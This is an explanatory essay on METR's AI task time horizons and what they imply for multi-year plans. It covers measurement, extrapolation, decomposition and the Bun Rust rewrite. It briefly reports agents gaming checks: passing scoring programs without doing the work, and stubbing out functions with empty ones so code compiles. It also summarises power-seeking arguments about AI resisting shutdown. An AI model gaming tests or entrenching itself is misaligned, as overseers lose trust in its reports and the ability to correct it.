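# What AI task horizons measured in hours say about plans that take years

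## How does a plan that takes years differ from a task that takes hours?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal someone has set by taking repeated steps with tools, such as running code or sending email. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent repairing a faulty program reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, checks the error and tries again until the program works or the agent gives up.

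Researchers often rate agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. The best-known rating comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Saying that an AI "can do a day-long task" therefore roughly means that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person a day. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can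 finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A working week is around forty hours, whereas some accounts of AI risk suppose a system that works for years to entrench itself, so that an organisation would find it costly or difficult to switch off or replace. The reasoning starts from planning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that use a model of the world to plan and pursue objectives, much as a person plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. If the model is good enough to predict what would happen when people try to turn the system off, then staying on and gaining influence will look useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith does not assume that the objectives are long-term, so the argument does not strictly need a plan lasting years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts more weight on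 duration, and warns that advanced planning abilities may bring dangerous long-term goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, single out agents that plan "over a long time horizon" far more effectively than humans, and propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable ones.

"Time horizon" means different things on METR's page and in that proposal. METR uses it to measure how much human work a task contains, while Bengio and Cohen's group use it to mean how far ahead an agent plans. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, and a reader who hears that horizons have reached a week may easily confuse the two.

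### Labour time and calendar span

Labour time is the hours of work a skilled person would put into a task or plan. Calendar span is the time from the start of a plan to its outcome, including the waiting. The two are nearly the same for a translator with a contract to finish by Friday, but a gardener who plants an apple tree spends an afternoon digging and then waits several years for a proper crop.

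METR's time horizon measures human labour, not the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Writing for METR, one of the main contributors to the original time-horizon paper describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour serial task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the next move depends on what the person has already tried.

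METR's task horizons include very little waiting. METR asks its human experts to finish as quickly as they can and gives them self-contained tasks, so they never wait three weeks for a supplier to reply or until spring for a committee to meet. METR's own evaluations show how far calendar time can exceed working time outside such conditions. The thousand or so agent runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious results.

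*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several other ways to measure length, including tool calls, clock time, the number of sessions and the number of changes an agent makes to the outside world, and concludes that no single count of steps defines a long task. It proposes calling a task long when the outcome depends on keeping track of the situation, respecting dependencies, or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. This sensible definition can include plans that take very little labour. It also makes clear that the difficulty comes from what happens over the years, not from elapsed time alone. If nothing happened while the gardener waited, an agent could pause for five years and resume.

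### What the years bring in

The most obvious difference is that feedback is slow and scarce. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes the usual short test of an agent as one with a clear goal, a short period of action and a quick result. For the apple grower's choice of variety, the feedback delay (the time between an action and the first evidence of whether it worked) is several years, and after that the grower gets only one harvest a year. Because of the delay, the grower may plant a whole field of the wrong tree before tasting the first bad apple. Because harvests are scarce, the grower also struggles to learn what went wrong. If the sixth year's crop is poor, the cause might be the variety, the soil, the pruning or a late frost, and one harvest is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions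 caused a later result.

Chen and colleagues built delayed feedback and hidden information into a simulated software company that an agent must run for 500 days. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days to weeks, and the effects of mistakes show up later, as customers leave and the company's reputation falls. The agent never sees how satisfied customers are and has to infer it from cancellations, support records and simulated social media posts.

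Plans that take years are also more exposed to events the planner does not control. A family selling one house to buy another can do everything properly and still lose the purchase because their buyer loses a job or interest rates rise. Such events largely spare short tasks, partly because less can happen in an afternoon and partly because test designers keep them out. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives an example from Scalyr, a company its author founded to analyse the logs of large web applications. Midway through building the company, the founders abruptly lost their largest customer and struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, they decided that their real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply, which they had first regarded as a minor detail, and they spent several years extending it. They needed to see that the original plan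 had stopped making sense, since executing it better would not have helped much, and they needed enough money and time left to choose another.

Some steps in a plan that takes years also allow no second attempt. A person who resigns from a job to open a shop cannot withdraw the resignation after a bad first winter, whereas a programmer who breaks something can usually return to yesterday's version. When METR tests an agent, it runs each task six times from a fresh start, but an organisation cannot go back to its starting point and try again. Retrying does not always help on short tasks either. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. But where a retry can help, it takes little effort, and a program can pick out the attempt that worked.

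Short tasks can also include irreversible steps. In the running example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two had any outside effect, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, and those two determined how the run turned out. The example shows that hours of work are a poor predictor of where a plan is fragile. Plans that take years differ in being harder to restart and to rehearse. According to *lessons on project management from how big things get done*, a set of forum notes on Bent Flyvbjerg's book about large projects, planners can almost never try out a big project for real beforehand because the trial would be too expensive, unsafe, or far too slow.

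Finally, other people keep reopening the decision behind a plan that takes years. Re-planning means revising the remaining steps of a plan in light of what has happened. Agents often do this on short tasks, such as when a program fails to run. In an organisation, much of it happens on a fixed schedule, through organisational cycles. These are recurring points at which an organisation reopens its decisions, such as an annual budget, a contract renewal or a change of management. For example, a village committee may need four years to save for a new roof on its hall. At each annual meeting, the members may elect a new treasurer who would rather spend the money on the car park, and who was not there when everyone agreed on the roof.

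Unlike the lost customer or the rise in interest rates, the meeting has a date known in advance. Its outcome is still uncertain, and the roof's supporters must argue for it again each time, with less money than they need and no roof to show. Time horizons offer little guidance on this sort of work. An author writing for METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. METR's suite had no tasks with repeated human interaction, so the author concluded that the question had no right answer.

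### Changing supplier over three budget years

Suppose an organisation wants to change suppliers over three budget years. The plan would be much the same for payroll software or laboratory materials. One person, or one agent, is in charge. The work consists of comparing offers, writing the budget case, arranging a trial, negotiating, transferring the records and dealing with complaints. It takes about 300 hours over 36 months, or about two hours a week.

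During that time the organisation goes through three budget rounds. The contract with the old supplier comes up for renewal once, and if the organisation misses the deadline for giving notice, it may have to wait for the next renewal. The management changes once, which gives someone who never approved the plan the power to stop it. There is no clear result before month 30, five-sixths of the way through, because the new supplier needs that long to do enough work for anyone to compare its costs and faults with the old supplier's.

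A software project could take the same 300 hours. An engineer writes a program that converts a large archive of records from an old format to a new one, and has tests that compare the converted records with the originals. At forty hours a week, the project takes seven and a half weeks.

| | Software project | Change of supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Labour time | About 300 hours | About 300 hours |
| Calendar span | Under two months | 36 months |
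| Feedback | Test results within minutes, many times a day | No clear result before month 30 |
| Outside events | Few; the engineer controls the code and the tests | Prices, the conduct of both suppliers, a change of management |
| Steps with no second attempt | Few before release, since earlier versions remain available | Renewing the old contract or giving notice; signing the new one |
| Re-planning | Whenever a test fails, as the engineer sees fit | Also at three budget rounds, one renewal and one change of management, where others decide |

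The conversion program is a checkable task, which means another program can score the result soon after the work is finished. The change of supplier is closer to a judgement task, whose quality only experts or later events can assess. Even at month 30, people could dispute whether the change worked. Costs may have fallen because the new supplier is better or because prices fell everywhere, and nobody can rerun the three years with the old supplier to find out.

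If only labour time mattered, the two projects would be equally hard and agents would soon manage both. Three doublings take a forty-hour horizon to 320 hours. Faisal puts the recent pace at about one doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, agents would complete 300-hour tasks with a 50% success rate by about the autumn of 2027. Whether that date applies to the change of supplier depends on the other rows of the table.

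Hour for hour, though, the software project is probably harder, so those rows don't prove that the change of supplier is the harder of the two. The engineer has to hold many details in mind at once, and a mistake in the second week can spoil the work of the sixth. Each step in the supplier plan is simpler (a letter, a spreadsheet, an awkward meeting), and the long gaps leave plenty of time to prepare the next one. An agent with good records might handle that comfortably. The two kinds of work also differ less in practice, because software projects take on the same features as the supplier plan as they grow. Scalyr, for example, took ten years and roughly a hundred person-years of work, and it had customers who could leave.

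Few people doubt that an agent able to do a week's work can write the letter or fill in the spreadsheet, but they disagree about what it takes to turn three years of such steps into a change of supplier. One view is that long plans are mostly chains of short tasks, so an agent that reliably finishes tasks of a week or two could keep a project of any size moving. Cotra (2026) describes this possibility in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but doubts that it will fully work. Second Thoughts draws on the experience at Scalyr to argue the opposite view, that long plans need abilities that short tasks do not test, such as spotting a pattern in months of small failures or finding a new direction after the old one has failed.

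## What does a task time horizon measure, and how long has it become?

How much a time horizon of a working week supports either view depends on how METR calculates it. People and AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR uses the people's times to set the length of each task, then fits a curve relating that length to how often the agents succeed.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR begins with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced early in 2026, has 228 of them, ranging from jobs that take a person a second to a few that take more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 66 are short software tasks, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems where the aim is mostly to optimise something. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen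 and Fithian, 2026) quotes two typical instructions, "implement this function" and "train this classifier". Each task comes with a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which limits how much one very slow person can lengthen a task. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would make it two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

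METR then runs each agent on each task six times (eight in some rounds), starting afresh each time and limiting how much text the agent can process and how long it can run. Some agents satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Software and human reviewers look for such cheating, and the reviewers correct the affected scores.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's passes and failures. METR uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty. The formula is:

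p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and its slope, β, sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the denominator is 2 and p is one half, whatever the slope. METR picks the h and β that make the agent's record most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that sixteen versions of one puzzle count for as much as four unrelated tasks. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

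### One agent's curve

Anyone who knows an agent's 50% and 80% horizons can recover the whole curve. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's two figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The longer is about 5.5 times the shorter, which makes β about 0.81. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
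|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, GPT-5 fails a third of the tasks that would take a person an hour and completes about a quarter of those that would take a full working day. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to which particular jobs the agent can do.

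The formula can be applied to much longer tasks. A person working full time puts in about 2,000 hours a year, and for a task that long the curve gives GPT-5 a 0.4% success rate. This figure is extrapolated from results on much shorter tasks. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, so, as METR points out, the tasks do little to pin down the far end of the curve.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. It also failed a few very easy tasks. The formula gives a strong agent almost no chance of failing such tasks, so these failures flattened the fitted curve. When METR refitted the curve as though Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

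The original curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 1 in 22 chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, and the refitted curve gives it at most a 1 in 150 chance, but there is no reason to believe either estimate. By these estimates, an agent that did better on quarter-hour tasks would seem about seven times less likely to complete a year's work.

### What the hours refer to

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human eight hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work unattended for that long. The people METR times know nothing about a project before they start, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might need much less time, so a task that METR counts as a week of human work may take well under a week for the person who would otherwise do it.

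The figure also describes a narrow range of work, not what AI can do in general. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. When METR applied its method to tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Those figures are for models from 2025, and METR found that horizons in other fields were growing exponentially too.

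A manager can't necessarily hand over a job just because it is shorter than the horizon. A 50% success rate may be fine where a bad result is obvious and easy to discard, but Kwa notes that some jobs are worth automating only when the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR publishes no horizon for that kind of reliability. GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but a handful of odd failures at that end of the curve can change the estimate a lot. Kwa estimates that a proper measurement would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

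The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because the instructions specify what counts as success. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's tasks also don't involve working with others, as most human projects that last months do. Kwa gives this as one reason speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". Another is that METR has never precisely defined the range of work its tasks represent, so two researchers could each make a sensible collection of longer tasks and get quite different trends.

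### The record so far

METR published its first results in March 2025, when the leading agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that trend continued for another two to four years, until some time between March 2027 and March 2029, METR expected agents to manage a wide range of week-long tasks.

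Time Horizon 1.1 replaced the original 170 tasks with 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower horizons for older agents and higher ones for newer agents made the trend steeper, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The two trends covered mostly the same agents, and METR thought the change probably came from a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks.

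| Agent | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

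The first four rows are METR's initial estimates on the new tasks, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. Only the Opus 4.6 row includes this correction, so it is not perfectly comparable with the others.

The intervals widen as the horizons grow, because the test has few tasks that strong agents cannot do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

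METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the agent cheated. The longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 is less than a ninth as long as the upper figure.

METR needed longer tasks and added them in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. It describes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which agents did less well. Faisal lists GPT-6 Astra among the agents with a time horizon of about a working week.

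Agents therefore reached a one-week time horizon about four months before the earliest date METR had suggested in March 2025. The pace also surprised people close to the work. In January 2026, Cotra's best guess was that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and she gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Statisticians and METR itself have checked whether the horizons are about right and whether they are growing as fast as METR reports. The reported growth has held up better than the horizons themselves.

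Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' results, and compared it with human time. The assumption was close to correct over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

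This mostly affects agents from the GPT-4 period, and for the strongest agents the old and new curves nearly coincide. It matters more for future horizons. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 100 hours and 1,000 hours were about equally hard for an agent, a modest improvement could carry the horizon from one to the other in a few months. If difficulty instead rose sharply at 100 hours, horizons would seem to stall while the agents kept improving.

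The same analysis supports the view that agents have improved remarkably fast. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that was not expressed in hours, and after rescaling, it followed METR's published trend almost exactly. So the rise in ability on these tasks looks real, and the conversion of ability into hours is the weaker part of the method.

The human times behind that conversion are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose lengths have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total and include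 all five from RE-Bench, also lowers the horizon, from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks.

Other corrections raise horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though a failed six-hour attempt suggests the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

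If every task is twice as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the rate, and ErnestScribbler describes one that the available data cannot rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster and made the tasks look shorter than they are. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 also changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments did. METR likewise considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

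### Extending the trend to a year of work

A starting point of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months are enough to calculate when horizons would reach a given length. Dividing the target length in hours by 40 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. Reaching 300 hours, the amount of work in the change of supplier, takes about 2.9 doublings, and reaching 2,000 hours takes about 5.6. The table also gives the results for two slower rates that METR has measured.

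| Doubling time | Months to 300 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | About 10 | About 20 |
| 131 days (since 2023, on Time Horizon 1.1) | About 13 | About 24 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | About 19 | About 36 |

At the latest rate, agents would reach a time horizon of one human working year in the summer of 2028, and at the slowest rate in the table, towards the end of 2029. An error in the starting point would change these dates only slightly. If the true horizon today is 20 or 80 hours, each date moves by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the latest rate. Requiring more reliability makes a bigger difference. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 10. If the ratio stays in that range, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 9 to 12 months after they reach 50%.

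The growth rate can change, as it has before. METR's original trend projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, while the latest rate projects it in the summer of 2027. Kwa thinks growth will eventually become faster than exponential, arguing that a fully general AI would have no upper limit to its horizon, but adds that there is little data on how quickly this would happen. Naam (2026), however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart already greatly overstate what agents manage in real work, based on internal figures from OpenAI and Google.

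Even if the trend holds, the dates refer only to labour time. METR's formula describes a task only by the hours a person would need, so it gives the same chance of success to 300 hours of converting records as to 300 hours of changing supplier. A faster agent would not shorten the wait for results either. Suppose horizons reach 300 hours in October 2027 and an agent starts changing the supplier that month. It might do all the paperwork in a fraction of the time a person would need, but the organisation would still have to wait 30 months, until April 2030, to compare the two suppliers.

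METR could not easily settle the matter by adding such work to its collection. Four timed attempts at one 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours, about four years of one person's work, and Nguyen and Fithian already think it will be difficult to go much beyond 30 hours. The change of supplier needs far less labour but would be even harder to test, because METR would have to find four organisations willing to start from the same position, with the same existing contract and budget, and then wait three years for the first human times.

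## Can a plan lasting years be carried out as a chain of short tasks?

The 300 hours of work in the change of supplier consist of letters, spreadsheets, phone calls and meetings, few of which take longer than a day. If an agent can do each of these and keep them in order, the length of the whole plan may not matter much. Splitting a long project into shorter tasks that different workers can do separately is called decomposition, and it is the best reason to think that a horizon measured in hours is informative about plans that take years.

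Cotra, who works at METR, argues that work becomes easier to split as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and several people could not usefully share the work because each step depends on the last. A simple browser game takes about a day and is a little easier to split, but whoever writes the rules keeps needing to change the graphics. In a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock control. On this view, most big software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred half-minute tasks. Cotra says one possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

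If all work were like this, agents that consistently finished 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the goal, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that none needed to know the whole project. Finishing tasks consistently means a higher success rate than the 50% METR usually uses. At the latest growth rate, the 50% horizon would reach 80 hours in spring 2027 and the 80% horizon around the beginning of 2028.

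Cotra thinks splitting a long project into short tasks probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit a lot from an intuitive grasp of the bigger picture, which no list of tasks completely captures. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers without that grasp could carry it out might take two months. Decomposition would then shorten the longest single job from six months to two. At the latest growth rate, horizons triple in just under six months, so decomposition would bring the project within reach only that much sooner. Cotra thinks it might still work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are so cheap and patient that they could do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams do. In March 2026 she was unsure how far this would go over the next several months.

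In the same post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra passes on a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs. The two have been close on METR's tasks so far. On longer projects, one person's time could become much longer than the team's, and horizons measured in one person's hours might then rise sharply while agents improved at a steady pace. In the change of supplier, the calendar time is the longer of the two. One person can do the work in 300 hours, but even a team of fifty would have to wait until month 30 for the results. Waiting is not difficult in itself, so a fair measure of difficulty might leave it out. But large software projects split well because their parts can be done at the same time, and that isn't true of every project that takes years.

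### An AI with no longest task

Richard Ngo put forward a similar idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), before METR had measured any horizons. Ngo proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-hour AGI could sit exams and diagnose patients, a one-day AGI could negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI could found a startup. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Ngo stops there because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into parts that do not require the full context.

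Ngo's scale covers much more than METR's tasks do, so a software agent with a one-week horizon is not a one-week AGI. Ngo also treated writing a plan and following it as different abilities. In 2023, Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans in many fields, but expected the best humans to remain better at sticking to a plan over several days.

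One commenter on Ngo's post objected that it matters what a person does during the month. The commenter had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, they could immediately list how a weaker laser would affect the rest of it. Most of the time had gone into building that understanding, and a worker who joined for one piece of the project would not have had it. A month spent following a very long story is different, because several readers can each take a part. The supplier plan involves both kinds of work. Two agents could easily compare half the offers each, but learning which managers will object, and why, takes many meetings.

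Ngo's scale also suggests that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If horizons kept doubling at a steady rate, an agent that reliably does any task that takes a person ten years would need four more doublings to manage tasks of 160 years, but it is hard to name a skill that only the longer tasks would need. An agent with all the relevant skills would have no longest task. Going from a finite horizon to an unlimited one takes infinitely many doublings, so they would have to come faster and faster to fit into a finite time. For example, if the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, all of them would fit into 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours after about 16 months, instead of 20 at a steady rate.

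A reader of the blog of AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied that even a superintelligent AI would be a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 10 years to 100 and then 1,000 but would always be finite. That is a good objection if "horizon" has METR's meaning, since there may always be tasks so long that the agent fails half the time. It is weaker against Ngo's scale, which compares AI with people. People also fail at most very ambitious projects, so an AI could do better than them on projects of every length and still be unreliable on very long ones.

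Neither version of the argument gives a date for the acceleration. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November was again 3.6 months, so there is no clear sign yet of a slowdown or an acceleration.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

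Agents have already finished software projects far longer than their measured horizons. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files, and that the translation took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. It would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is roughly 6,000 hours of work, or 150 times a forty-hour horizon. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to present the project favorably. But the translated version works, and Anthropic's own coding tool has run on it since June.

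Sumner began the translation project by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Other agents then made a table of how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two more checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them. At one stage the new code produced about 16,000 errors when the agents tried to compile it (turn it into a program that runs). They sorted the errors by part of the program, shared them out and fixed them, and then did the same with failing tests.

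Sumner watched for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and left the code to them. Within two minutes of the first full run, agents sharing a copy of the code were disrupting each other's work, so Sumner forbade the commands responsible in the instructions. Later, some agents got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem went away within hours.

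The project was easy to divide because its goal was fixed. The old program defined almost every detail of what the new one should do, so nobody had to reconsider the aim halfway through. The team had also written Bun's tests in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. The roughly 60,000 tests made more than a million separate checks. An agent working on one small part did not need to understand the rest, because the tests would show if it had broken something elsewhere.

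Cotra mentions other projects that would have taken people weeks or months, including a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a giant game, and describes them all as very well specified. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is likewise about software engineering (SWE) work whose results can be checked easily and with few resources.

Even with all those tests, the Bun translation introduced 19 known faults, since corrected. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The change of supplier has no such tests. An agent can finish the budget case without knowing whether the finance director will accept it, and a second agent reviewing the draft won't know either.

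### Planning far ahead and acting on the next step

Even without a fixed specification, a long plan can still proceed in short steps. Engineers who control chemical plants and vehicles often use a method called receding-horizon planning. "Horizon" here means how far ahead the planner looks, not METR's measure of task length. The method works like this:

1. Observe the current position.
2. Work out the best sequence of actions for a fixed period ahead, such as the next six months.
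3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Observe what happened.
5. Move the period forward and plan again from the new position.

Ngo makes a similar point, remarking that the best plans are often of the form "try X, see what happens, iterate". This method works well when there are surprises, because a poor forecast for month 20 does little harm if the planner will have revised it many times by then. Each round is also a short task. For the supplier plan, it might take a day a month, well within a forty-hour horizon.

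The difficulty is in judging where the period ahead will leave the plan. At each round, the planner looks for the actions that maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N + V(s_N)

Here r₁ to r_N are the net gains from each of the next N steps, s_N is the position after those steps, and V(s_N) is the planner's estimate of all the net gains that will follow from that position. The planner would only need to look one step ahead if V were perfect, but without V it would choose whatever brought gains soonest.

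Without a V, an agent that looked only six months ahead would never start the supplier plan. For most of the first 30 months, each six-month period contains meetings, fees and complaints but no clear savings, so it would always cost less to do nothing and let the old contract renew. To do better, the agent needs to know the value of being partway through the plan, such as having a promising new supplier but no results at month 12.

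Suppose the agent must decide at month 12 whether to give the old supplier notice. Going ahead will cost another £60,000 and save £200,000 if it works. If the agent puts the chance of success at 60%, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 200,000 − 60,000 = £60,000, so it gives notice. If the real chance is 25%, going ahead is worth minus £10,000, and the agent should have renewed the contract.

Replanning every month does not fix this mistake. From month 12 to month 30 the agent can account for every delay and price change, but it learns little about whether the new supplier will turn out better, so it may replan 18 times with the same wrong estimate. A sensible agent would arrange a trial and talk to the supplier's other customers before giving notice, which would help, although suppliers tend to behave well during trials. People who have changed suppliers before can draw on how those changes turned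 out. An AI also needs a source for its estimates, and learning them from results that arrive years later is a separate problem.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead to see the deadlines. If it needs four months to prepare the decision on notice but looks only three months ahead, it will start too late. This problem is much easier to fix, because the agent can put the date in a calendar.

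### How failures multiply

Agents also make mistakes while carrying out good plans. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of how these mistakes add up. Each minute of a task, counted in human working time, carries the same chance of a failure that ruins the whole task. An agent's chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life. If t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the formula is:

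success = 2^(−t/h)

Under the model, an agent's chance of success falls as the work gets longer. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent with a forty-hour horizon would complete a 300-hour plan about 0.6% of the time.

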